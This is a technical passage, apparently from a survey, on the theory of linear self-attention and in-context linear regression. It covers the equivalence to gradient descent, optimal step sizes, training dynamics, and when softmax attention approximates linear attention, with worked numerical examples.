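| Some query can select any key, if the key matrix keeps all coordinates | Fails for keys that are averages of others |

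## Linear self-attention and what it makes solvable

Theorists who drop softmax usually study linear self-attention without normalisation or feed-forward layers, trained on in-context linear regression. Averages over random prompts are easy to compute in this model, so theorists can find the best weights exactly and sometimes follow training from start to finish.

### Building the layer

Take one attention head and leave out the softmax and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Queries and keys then matter only through their inner product, $k_j^\top q_i=z_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q z_i$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are tokens. Values matter only through $W_OW_Vz_j$. Two matrices can therefore replace four:

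$$Q=W_K^\top W_Q,\qquad P=W_OW_V.$$

With the tokens as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the layer used by Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, is

$$Z\;\mapsto\;Z+\frac1n\,PZM\,(Z^\top QZ),\qquad Z=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_n&x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_n&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The prompt has $n$ example pairs and one query $x_q$, whose label is missing. The product $Z^\top QZ$ contains every attention score. The mask $M$ is the identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero, which stops the query from acting as a key or value. The first $Z$ is the residual connection, and $1/n$ turns the sum over examples into an average.

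Merging the matrices doesn't change which functions are possible if key vectors have at least as many coordinates as token vectors. Narrower heads restrict the rank of $Q$.

### One step of gradient descent by hand

Write $w$ for the linear rule behind a prompt, so that $y_i=w^\top x_i$ and the right answer is $w^\top x_q$. Let $P$ have a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Let $Q$ have a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix $A$ in its top left block and zeros elsewhere. Then $Pz_j=(0,y_j)$, and the score between example $j$ and the query is $x_j^\top Ax_q$. The layer changes the query's label entry from 0 to

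$$\hat y=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n y_j\,x_j^\top A\,x_q .$$

Now fit a linear predictor $u$ to the same examples by gradient descent. Its squared error and gradient are

$$R(u)=\frac1{2n}\sum_i(u^\top x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \nabla R(u)=\frac1n\sum_i(u^\top x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

At $u=0$ the gradient is $-\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $u_1=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_ix_i$. The prediction $u_1^\top x_q$ equals the layer's output when $A=\eta I$.

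For example, let the rule be $w=(2,1)$, with examples $x_1=(1,0)$, $y_1=2$ and $x_2=(1,1)$, $y_2=3$. The query is $(1,2)$, so the right answer is 4. With $\eta=1$, gradient descent gives $u_1=\frac12\big(2(1,0)+3(1,1)\big)=(2.5,1.5)$ and predicts 5.5. The attention layer gives the two examples scores of 1 and 3, so it also outputs $\frac12(2\cdot1+3\cdot3)=5.5$.

The match between linear attention and gradient descent is algebraic and does not depend on the task. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that linear attention on arbitrary tokens equals one gradient step from zero weights on the error of reconstructing those tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that a linear attention layer "does gradient descent", and more informative to ask which step minimises the training loss.

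### The best single layer

The isotropic case takes a few lines. Suppose the inputs and the rule are standard normal in $d$ dimensions and $A=aI$. With $S=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, the prediction is $a\,w^\top Sx_q$. Gaussian moments give $\mathbb E[S]=I$ and $\mathbb E[S^2]=\big(1+\frac{d+1}{n}\big)I$, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert(I-aS)w\rVert^2=d\Big(1-2a+a^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n}\Big).$$

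This is smallest at $a=n/(n+d+1)$, where it equals $d(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. In the worked example $n=d=2$, so the best step size is 0.4 and the prediction falls from 5.5 to 2.2. This prediction is too low for this prompt, but the step size is the best on average.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved that no other choice of $P$ and $Q$ does better. They also solved the case where the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$. The best $A$ then has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, and its eigenvalues are

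$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

This is preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. For $n=20$ and input variances of 4 and 1, the step sizes are 0.22 and 0.77. Both are smaller than the inverse variances, 0.25 and 1. The sum in the denominator shrinks the steps because 20 examples give a noisy estimate.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, independently proved the isotropic result with noisy labels. Their step size works out to $n/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$ when the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the layer averages over examples. They also proved that the best layer still takes one gradient descent step on a linear regression loss when the training labels come from a randomly drawn neural network, because the layer cannot use the extra structure in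 the labels.

"Optimal" here means the best such layer, which can still be a poor predictor. With $d=5$ and $n=20$, its expected error is 1.15, while always predicting zero gives 5. Least squares gives exactly 0, since 20 noiseless examples determine a rule in five dimensions. Mahankali and colleagues trace the gap to a matrix inverse. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus the mean squared distance between the layer's implied predictor and that of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). Ridge regression has to invert a matrix built from the examples in the prompt, which a linear attention layer cannot do. In the worked example, the inverse of $S$ is

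$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix},$$

and using it as $A$ would recover $w=(2,1)$ in one step. But training fixes $A$ before the prompt arrives, so $A$ can suit only the average prompt.

### Whether training finds the best layer

The loss is not convex, because the prediction depends on the product of $P$ and $Q$. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) nevertheless proves that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the global minimum of the average loss over infinitely many prompts. The proof assumes that training starts with only the bottom right entry of $P$ and the top left block of $Q$ nonzero, that the block is positive semidefinite, and that both are small and equal in overall size. These conditions keep the two matrices balanced throughout training. The paper leaves other random starts to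 future work.

A one-dimensional case with very long prompts shows the effect of training both matrices. If $p$ and $a$ are their relevant entries, the loss is proportional to $(1-pa)^2$. When both start at 0.01, their product $m$ follows $\dot m=2m(1-m)$. If $p$ is instead fixed at 1 and only $a$ is trained, starting from zero, the product is $1-e^{-t}$.

| Time | Product, both trained | Product, $p$ fixed |
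|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 6.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Training both gives a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss, because each entry's gradient is proportional to the other entry. Fixing one removes the plateau. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, fix the value matrix to obtain an exact solution for a finite set of training prompts. The prediction is then linear in the remaining weights $\theta$, and the loss is quadratic, with curvature matrix $H$. If weight decay makes $H$ invertible, the weights follow

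$$\theta(t)=\theta^*+e^{-Ht}\big(\theta(0)-\theta^*\big),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum. This formula predicts the training and test error of an individual run at any time. A theorist interested in sudden learning would need to leave both matrices trainable.

Merging queries and keys changes training for the same reason. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) reports that Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe found that merged and separate weights can follow markedly different paths during training. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) says the merged model has two families of stationary points, and the training loss drops as the weights escape from the family near zero. For separate weights, it analyses one active head at a time while the others do not change. If a head's key and query are each a single number, the head can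 fit only one direction of the inputs, so the loss falls in stages as more heads start to learn.

These stages also depend on the optimiser and the starting weights. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the heads of a linear attention model all learn at the same time under spectral gradient flow, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) starts the weights at small multiples of the identity, and training then only rescales the inputs along fixed directions.

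Two experiments found less difference between merged and separate weights. Ahn and colleagues saw largely similar loss curves for both in their optimisation study. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) also found similar training dynamics, but separate weights gave a lower test error when the number of training prompts was below the square of the input dimension. Merging is therefore safe for claims about the best possible layer, but claims about how training proceeds should be checked with separate weights.

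### Longer prompts and different inputs

Zhang and colleagues' solution also gives the error when test prompts differ in length from training prompts. If we ignore the dependence on dimension and covariance, the excess error is of order $1/m+1/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples per training prompt and $m$ is the number per test prompt. For standard normal inputs in five dimensions and no noise, the exact errors are as follows.

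| Examples per training prompt | Error with 20 test examples | 200 test examples | Unlimited test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1.42 | 0.15 | 0.004 |

Training on short prompts teaches the model to take small steps, which leaves an error that no amount of test data removes. A model trained on long prompts does worse on short ones because its steps are too large for them.

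Zhang and colleagues also found that the trained layer still works with new kinds of labels, including noisy ones, but not with a new input distribution. If all inputs in a long test prompt are twice as large as in training, the labels double too. The layer multiplies a label and two inputs, so its prediction grows by a factor of 8, but the right answer only doubles. Training on prompts with varied input distributions did not fix this. Large nonlinear Transformers were more robust in their experiments, so this result about linear attention should not be extended to them.

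### Several layers, several steps

Putting a minus sign in front of $A$ lets layers take successive steps. Each example's label entry then becomes $y_i-u_1^\top x_i$, the error that remains after the first step, and the next layer fits a correction to these errors. The query's entry holds the prediction with its sign reversed, so the model flips the sign at the end. (The loss printed in Ahn, Cheng and colleagues has a plus sign where this convention needs a minus.)

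In the worked example, the remaining errors after one step are $-0.5$ and $-1$. The scores are still 1 and 3, so the second layer changes the prediction by $\frac12(-0.5\cdot1-1\cdot3)=-1.75$, from 5.5 to 3.75. Two more layers give predictions of 4.25 and 4.06, which are converging on the right answer of 4.

The theorems are weaker for deeper networks. For two layers restricted to this form, with symmetric $A$ matrices and isotropic data, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved that some global minimum has diagonal $A$ matrices. For more layers, they assumed inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ and rules with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, and proved that the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero among networks whose $A$ matrices are multiples of $\Sigma^{-1}$. Such points need not be minima, and training might not reach them. But in experiments with three layers, five dimensions and 20 examples, the Adam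 optimiser found matrices of this form, and the loss fell almost to zero.

Without the restriction on $P$, trained networks learn a better algorithm than plain gradient descent. von Oswald and colleagues observed this in networks with two and five layers and called the algorithm GD++. Besides updating the labels, each layer multiplies every input by $I-\gamma S$, which shrinks the inputs most along the directions in which they vary most. Gradient descent converges faster when the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is close to 1. For the two inputs of the worked example, one such update with $\gamma=0.4$ reduces this ratio from 6.9 to 1.8. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues proved that this algorithm, too, corresponds to parameter settings where the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily small.

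There are few proofs that training converges for models with more than one layer. *Dynamical Behaviors of the Gradient Flows for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes one for a looped model, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Training reaches nearly the lowest possible loss, but the proof relies on restrictive assumptions about the data and the initial weights.

### Exact error curves

The results so far mostly assume unlimited training prompts. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) calculates the error for a finite number $B$ of prompts, with rules drawn from a fixed list of $k$. Lu, Letey and colleagues set the part of $P$ that acts on the inputs to zero and merged the one remaining relevant entry of $P$ into $Q$. The prediction is then linear in a single matrix of about $d^2$ weights, and training is ordinary ridge regression.

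They let $d$, $n$, $k$ and $B$ all grow while $n/d$, $k/d$ and $\tau=B/d^2$ stay fixed. When the prompts are also long, the rules numerous and the regularisation negligible, the error on a new rule is

$$1-\tau+\frac{\rho}{1-\tau}\quad(\tau<1),\qquad \frac{\rho\,\tau}{\tau-1}\quad(\tau>1),$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance and the noiseless labels have variance 1. For $d=100$ and $\rho=0.01$, this gives the following errors.

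| Training prompts | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 11,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.52 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises sharply near 10,000 prompts, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. At 10,000 prompts the model has just enough weights to fit every noisy label exactly, but doing so requires weights with extreme values. Regularisation flattens the peak.

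When the prompts are long and numerous, the gap between the error on new rules and on training rules disappears once the number of different training rules, $k$, exceeds the dimension $d$. Below that, the gap is roughly $1-k/d$, so a model trained on 50 rules in 100 dimensions fails to explain about half the variance of a new rule's labels. A predictor that memorised the training rules would need exponentially many of them to do well on new ones.

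Some of the derivations rest on heuristics, which Lu and colleagues support with simulations. They also trained softmax models, one with two blocks and feed-forward layers, and found that the peak again moved in proportion to $d^2$. They did not expect the algorithm to carry over to these models, so the experiment supports the scaling rule but not the exact curve.

### Learning in polynomial time

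Linear attention also allows a guarantee that does not depend on Gaussian data or a linear rule. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) considers one layer with any number of heads and tokens of width $D$. Each output coordinate is a weighted sum of fixed features, and each feature is a product of three token entries, summed over the prompt:

$$\Big(\sum_i z_{i,a}\,z_{i,b}\Big)\,z_{q,c}.$$

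Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are coordinates and $z_q$ is the last token. The heads only determine the weights of this sum, which form a $D^2\times D^2$ matrix whose rank is at most the number of heads. If the rank is unrestricted, finding the best weights is ordinary linear regression. Factorising the resulting matrix then gives a layer with at most $D^2$ heads. With on the order of $D^4/\epsilon$ training examples, the result is within $\epsilon$ of the best linear attention layer, even if no such layer fits the data well.

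The guarantee is for this regression method and does not show that gradient descent on the attention weights succeeds. The learned layer may also need far more heads than the layer it is compared with. For $D=512$, the matrix has 69 billion entries and the learned layer could have 262,144 heads.

The same features give a condition under which the training data determine the layer's function. If, once duplicate features are removed, no feature is a linear combination of the others on the training data, then any two linear attention layers that fit the data perfectly compute the same function on every input. This check does not carry over to softmax attention, because its output is not a linear function of a fixed finite list of features.

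### What the simplification gives up

Each layer is a cubic polynomial in the tokens, which limits what it can compute. With one-dimensional inputs and no noise, every masked layer with any number of heads predicts

$$\hat y=x_q\Big(a\sum_i x_i^2+b\sum_i x_iy_i+c\sum_i y_i^2\Big)$$

for some fixed $a$, $b$ and $c$. The right answer is a ratio, $x_q\sum_i x_iy_i/\sum_i x_i^2$. With $a=c=0$, the examples $(1,2)$ and $(3,6)$ require $b=1/10$, but two copies of $(1,2)$ require $b=1/2$. Nonzero $a$ and $c$ do not help, since the layer would also have to be right for every other slope.

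Adding layers raises the polynomial's degree but never produces a division. A stack of $K$ layers has degree at most $3^K$. Plain gradient descent reaches only degree $2K+1$ because it leaves the inputs unchanged, while GD++ can reach the full $3^K$. With three layers, the degrees are 7 and 27, which may be one reason training produces GD++ rather than plain gradient descent. A polynomial can approximate the missing inverse over a limited range of inputs, but outside that range it eventually grows without bound.

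Linear attention also cannot sharpen its focus on one token. The two examples in the worked prompt have scores of 1 and 3, and multiplying $Q$ by any number leaves their weights in the ratio 1 to 3. Softmax gives the second example 88% of the weight, and tripling $Q$ raises this to 99.8%. Linear attention can ignore a token completely only if its score is zero. This limits retrieval and some kinds of classification.

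The standard prompt format hides this weakness by putting each input and its label in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, they could not train a two-layer model with linear attention alone. The first layer needed softmax to copy each label next to its input. Selection matters less in some other tasks, such as ImageNet classification, where Sun, Li and colleagues measured 73.0% accuracy with linear attention and 76.5% with softmax.

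Finally, the factor $1/n$ has to be chosen by hand, whereas softmax computes its own divisor. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues describe the factor as a notational convenience that does not affect expressive power. This is true at a fixed prompt length, where $P$ can absorb it. But if a layer without the factor learns the best step for 20 noiseless examples in five dimensions, it multiplies the sum by $1/26$. Given 200 examples, its predictions are then on average 7.7 times too large. In a language model with a causal mask, each token attends to a different number of earlier tokens, so the factor would have to change from token to token.

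The factor can also encode which tokens count as data. In the reinforcement-learning model of Xie and colleagues, the layer writes each new estimate into the prompt as an extra token, but the divisor remains the number of original data tokens. The extra tokens have zero values, so they add nothing to the sum. Softmax would still give them positive weight, which would shrink the update as the prompt grows. The proof therefore does not apply unchanged to softmax attention.

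## When softmax attention behaves like linear attention

Softmax attention is close to a linear formula when its scores are small, when one head is subtracted from another with opposite scores, or when the prompt is long and its tokens are Gaussian. The size of the error can be calculated in each case. The formula exactly matches linear self-attention only when the tokens average to zero.

### Small scores

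Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so we can subtract the mean score $\bar a$ first. Write $c_j=a_j-\bar a$. If these differences are small, then $e^{c_j}\approx 1+c_j$. The $c_j$ sum to zero, so the denominator $\sum_j(1+c_j)$ is just the prompt length $L$, and

$$\text{softmax}(a)_j\approx\frac1L\big(1+a_j-\bar a\big).$$

The largest term left out is $\frac{1}{2L}\big(c_j^2-\overline{c^2}\big)$, where the bar again means an average over tokens. It grows with the square of the scores.

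| Scores | Softmax weights | Approximate weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.367, 0.332, 0.301 | 0.367, 0.333, 0.300 |
| 3, 0, −3 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 1.333, 0.333, −0.667 |

The approximation is off by about 0.001 in the first row and useless in the second. It gives a negative weight to any token whose score is more than 1 below the mean. In the three-token example, token 2's score is 1.41 below the mean, so the approximation gives it a weight of −0.14, while softmax gives it 0.06.

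Multiplying the weights by the values gives the output of the layer:

$$\text{output}_i\approx\bar v+\frac1L\sum_j(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)\,v_j .$$

Unlike linear self-attention, this approximation includes the plain average of the values, $\bar v$, which doesn't depend on the query, and subtracts the mean score from each score. When the scores are tiny, $\bar v$ makes up most of the output unless the values nearly cancel when averaged.

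Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, call linear attention a first-order approximation of softmax. They obtain it by expanding the exponential in the numerator and keeping only the term $s$, which drops the constant 1 that produces $\bar v$. They also trained language models of about 300 million parameters with the exponential replaced by its power series, cut off at different powers. As they added terms, the loss moved smoothly towards that of softmax, and the gap became negligible at the tenth power.

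For a score of 5, the exponential is about 148. The series gives 6 up to the first power and about 146 up to the tenth. The experiment suggests that language models benefit from scores well outside the range where the linear formula works. This evidence about the scores is indirect, because each model could adapt its weights to its own series. But cosine attention, whose scores lie between -1 and 1, gained nothing from the extra terms, as we would expect if the higher powers matter only for large scores.

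### Two heads of opposite sign

As von Oswald and colleagues found, a second head with opposite scores can cancel the unwanted average. If a small number $\gamma$ scales the scores, the rescaled difference between the two heads' weights tends to the centred scores:

$$\frac{\text{softmax}(\gamma s)_j-\text{softmax}(-\gamma s)_j}{2\gamma}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s_j-\bar s}{L}\qquad(\gamma\to0).$$

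The second-order terms are the same in both heads, so they cancel too. For fixed scores, the remaining error is of order $\gamma^2$. The table shows the combined weights for the worked example, multiplied by $L=3$ so they can be compared with the raw scores.

| $\gamma$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | −1.12 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | −1.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | −1.41 | 0.85 |
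| Limit (centred scores) | 0.57 | −1.41 | 0.85 |
| Raw scores | 1.13 | −0.85 | 1.41 |

The limit is centred linear attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that $2H$ softmax heads can imitate $H$ linear heads when the tokens average to zero, which is roughly true for in-context linear regression.

The same calculation explains why one softmax head does worse on that task. Suppose a head multiplies the inner products of the inputs by $\omega$ and its output by $\mu$. To first order it predicts

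$$\hat y\approx\mu\bar y+\frac{\mu\omega}{L}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j-\bar x)^\top x_q .$$

The second term is a step of gradient descent on centred inputs, and it has the right size when $\mu\omega$ is close to 1. The first term is then about $\bar y/\omega$, so a small $\omega$ magnifies the average label, which does not depend on the query, but a large $\omega$ makes the expansion inaccurate. With two opposite heads the average label cancels, so the scores can be made small enough for the expansion to be accurate.

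How much this costs follows from an approximate loss that He and colleagues derive for standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the noiseless labels have variance 1 and $\mu$ takes its best value, the error in excess of the noise is $N/(1+N)$, with

$$N_{\text{one head}}=\frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\cdot\frac{e^{d\omega^2}}{\omega^2},\qquad N_{\text{two heads}}=\frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\cdot\frac{\sinh(d\gamma^2)}{\gamma^2}.$$

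The first fraction in $\omega$ is smallest at $\omega=1/\sqrt d$, where it equals $e\,d$. The fraction in $\gamma$ falls to $d$ as $\gamma$ goes to zero. By this formula, one head needs $e\approx2.7$ times as many examples as two heads to reach the same error. With 40 examples, five dimensions and $\sigma^2=0.1$, the excess error is 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two.

He and colleagues trained softmax layers in this setting from random initial weights. The single head learned $\omega=0.52$ and $\mu=1.42$. The two heads learned $\omega=\pm0.127$ and $\mu=\pm3.50$, which amounts to a gradient step of size $2\times0.127\times3.50=0.89$, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.88. Layers with more heads learned nearly the same predictor as the two-head layer. In a four-head layer, for instance, two heads together acted as the negative head and one contributed nothing.

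The exponential is not essential on this task. When He and colleagues replaced it with $1+\tanh(s)$, $1+Cs$ and $(1+Cs)^2$, keeping the division by the sum, the two-head layers again learned gradient steps of size 0.88 to 1.01. Dividing by the sum matters more. They tested models trained on 40 examples with up to 100, and the error of softmax attention kept falling, while the error of linear attention with its fixed factor of 1/40 began to rise.

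For in-context linear regression, a theorem about one linear head is a reasonable guide to what two softmax heads can learn, but not to what one softmax head learns from a short prompt.

### Long prompts of Gaussian tokens

Boursier and Boyer use a limit in which the scores can be large. Suppose the tokens are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$. For a query $z$, let $u=W_K^\top W_Qz$, so that a token $z'$ has the score $u^\top z'$ (the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ is part of the weights here). As the prompt gets longer, the sums in softmax attention turn into averages over the distribution:

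$$\text{output}\;\longrightarrow\;W_V\,\frac{\mathbb E\big[z'e^{u^\top z'}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[e^{u^\top z'}\big]} .$$

The right-hand side is $W_V$ times the mean of a reweighted distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(u^\top z'-\tfrac12(z'-m)^\top\Gamma^{-1}(z'-m)\Big)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(z'-m-\Gamma u)^\top\Gamma^{-1}(z'-m-\Gamma u)\Big).$$

Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian with covariance $\Gamma$, but with mean $m+\Gamma u$. The exponential weights move the distribution without changing its shape. The limit is therefore

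$$W_Vm+W_V\Gamma W_K^\top W_Q\,z .$$

This is the small-score formula with the true mean and covariance in place of the averages over the prompt. For Gaussian tokens, all the higher-order terms vanish, so the formula holds for scores of any size.

Linear self-attention with a factor of $1/L$ tends instead to $W_V(\Gamma+mm^\top)W_K^\top W_Qz$. The two limits agree if $m=0$. If tokens are single numbers with mean 2 and variance 1, and all weights and the query are 1, softmax attention tends to 3 and linear attention to 5. LayerNorm doesn't remove this difference, because it subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates rather than the mean over tokens.

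### How long the prompt has to be

If the tokens are standard normal numbers and $W_V=1$, the scores have standard deviation $u$ and the limiting output is also $u$. But softmax attention returns a weighted average of the values, so its output cannot exceed the largest token in the prompt, which is about 3.2 for 1,000 tokens. If $u=5$, the output for a prompt of that length has almost no chance of coming near the limit.

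For long prompts, the standard error of the output is $\sqrt{e^{u^2}(1+u^2)/L}$. The exponential appears because a few tokens with large scores receive most of the attention weight. A standard error of 0.1 requires the following prompt lengths.

| Standard deviation of the scores | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 |
| 1 | 540 |
| 2 | 27,000 |
| 3 | 8.1 million |

Doubling the weights in $W_K^\top W_Q$ doubles $u$, and so does doubling the standard deviation of the tokens. This is why the approximation gets worse as either grows.

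Boursier and Boyer prove a general bound for tokens that are sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. If $\sigma\ge1$ measures the spread of the tokens, the mean squared distance between the output and its limit, averaged over prompts and queries, is at most

$$c_1\sigma^6\,\frac{\ln L}{L^{c_2/\sigma^2}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the dimension and the weights. The proof treats short and long queries separately. For short queries the scores are moderate, and the sums concentrate around their averages. For long queries it uses only the fact that the output is a weighted average of the values, and relies on such queries being rare. The boundary between the two groups is $\sqrt{\ln L/6}\,/(\sigma\lVert U\rVert)$, where $\lVert U\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $U=W_K^\top W_Q$ can stretch a vector. Larger weights or more varied tokens lower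 the boundary and leave more queries in the badly controlled group.

The bound proves convergence but is far too weak for choosing a prompt length $L$. Its slowest-decaying term contains the factor $L^{-1/(192\sigma^2\lVert U\rVert^2)}$. With $\sigma=\lVert U\rVert=1$, halving $L^{-1/192}$ takes $2^{192}$ times as many tokens.

Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, obtain sharper rates for averages over the layer's outputs. The errors in these averages fall as $L^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ below the usual 1/2. How far below depends on what they call the attention horizon, $\lVert\Sigma^{1/2}U\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the tokens. Like $u$ in the table, it measures how large the scores typically get. In the extreme case, where the weights are infinite and softmax picks the highest score, the error for Gaussian tokens falls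 only as $1/\sqrt{\ln L}$, so going from 1,000 tokens to a million reduces it by just 29%.

In ordinary self-attention, the query is also part of the prompt, which can delay convergence further. Suppose the tokens are standard normal in 64 dimensions, the query and key matrices are the identity, and the layer divides scores by 8. A token's scores with other tokens then have a standard deviation of about 1, but its score with itself is about 8. With 1,000 tokens, its attention weight on itself is about 64%. Boursier and Boyer leave the query out of the prompt in their proofs and correctly note that including it does not change the limit, but in this example the token's weight on itself is still about 2% at 100,000 tokens.

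### What carries over to training

Boursier and Boyer prove a similar bound for the gradients. This lets them compare gradient flow on finite prompts with gradient flow on infinite ones, where the layer is linear. If the infinite-prompt weights stay bounded and some conditions on the data hold, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a prompt length beyond which softmax training ends with an error at most $\varepsilon$ above the infinite-prompt result. In the proof, both flows start from the same weights. Their gradients are close, so their weights stay close for any fixed length of time, and after that the loss of the softmax model cannot increase.

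For noiseless in-context linear regression, they combine this theorem with Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof for linear attention to show that a single softmax head, started from the same special weights, reaches an error as close to zero as desired if the prompts are long enough. The inputs can have any invertible covariance. The result bounds the error but doesn't establish that the softmax weights converge or how long the prompts must be. With five standard normal inputs, a typical query's scores under the limiting weights have a standard deviation of about 1.5, for which the formula behind the table requires about 3,000 tokens.

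This is consistent with the finding that one softmax head does worse than two. The single head's error also tends to zero as prompts get longer, but it is larger than the two-head error at any given length.

In simulations with five-dimensional inputs and noisy labels, softmax and linear attention became more similar as prompts grew, in their outputs, their gradients and the paths their weights took from the same random start. Linear attention always had the lower error, though the gap shrank. When the inputs were correlated, the error approached the optimum more slowly, and the difference between the two paths was more erratic for short prompts. Boursier and Boyer had to restart some linear runs with a new random seed because they failed, whereas softmax training seemed more stable. A theorem about linear attention may therefore understate how reliably a softmax layer trains, even on a task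 that suits linear attention.

### Gaussian mixtures

The Gaussian limit does not capture softmax's ability to select tokens. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) shows this ability by drawing the tokens from several clusters. Cluster $k$ has mean $m_k$ and contains a share $\pi_k$ of the tokens, and all clusters have the same covariance $\Gamma$.

The exponential weights shift each cluster from $m_k$ to $m_k+\Gamma u$, as before. They also multiply the cluster's total weight by $e^{u^\top m_k+\frac12u^\top\Gamma u}$. The second part of the exponent is the same for every cluster and cancels, so the limit is

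$$W_V\Gamma u+W_V\sum_k\alpha_k(z)\,m_k,\qquad \alpha_k(z)=\frac{\pi_k\,e^{u^\top m_k}}{\sum_\ell\pi_\ell\,e^{u^\top m_\ell}} .$$

The first term is linear in the query. The second is a softmax over clusters, which Gabet and colleagues call a gate. Linear attention instead combines the clusters in the same proportions $\pi_k$ for every query.

Suppose half the tokens are drawn from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ and half from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, and let $W_V=1$. As the number of tokens grows, softmax attention tends to $u+2\tanh(2u)$. Linear attention tends to $5u$, which is also what softmax attention would give for a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture.

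| $u$ | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 15 |

The two columns agree for small $u$, as the small-score expansion predicts. For larger $u$, softmax attention concentrates on the cluster around 2, and its output then grows only because of the variance within that cluster. A longer prompt would not remove this difference, because both columns already describe infinite prompts.

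Clusters with the same mean can also compete if their covariances differ, because the gate contains the term $\frac12u^\top\Gamma_ku$. If two equally common clusters are centred on zero and have variances 1 and 4, the wider one gets 403 times as much weight at $u=2$. Centring the tokens is therefore not enough to make softmax attention linear.

The gate isn't always needed. Gabet and colleagues study a classification task in which two classes have different means and the same covariance, so that the best classifier is linear. Each prompt token contains a point $x$ and its label, 1 or −1. In the infinite-prompt limit, one softmax head computes

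$$f(x)=w^\top x+b+r\,g(s_0+s^\top x),\qquad g(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $w$, $b$, $r$ and $s$ depend on the attention weights and $s_0$ on the class proportions. The layer can ignore the gate by setting $r=0$, or make it constant by setting $s=0$. Unless the class means are exact opposites, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction.

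This doesn't prove that training succeeds, because the weights could grow without limit while the loss approaches its minimum. Gabet and colleagues prove convergence only from starting points near certain optimal weights, or from special starting points when the classes are equally common and have opposite means. A claim that the best classifier is linear can therefore hold for softmax attention too, but how training reaches that classifier needs a separate proof. For other tasks, such as removing noise from a mixture, Gabet and colleagues prove that no linear attention network can replace the gate.

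### Gaussian tokens and text

In-context linear regression satisfies the Gaussian assumption by construction. For a fixed rule $w$, each token $(x,\,w^\top x)$ is Gaussian if $x$ is.

Text is very different because a language model's input vectors come from a finite vocabulary. Before any position information is added, the tokens form a mixture of clusters with no spread, so $\Gamma=0$ in the mixture formula, which removes the linear term and leaves only the gate. Later layers mix information between tokens, which may blur the clusters but need not produce a Gaussian. For example, GPT-2's unusually large first-token vector does not fit a Gaussian.

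Words in a text are not independent either. The causal mask also limits how much a long document helps, because the tenth token attends to at most ten tokens, however many follow it.

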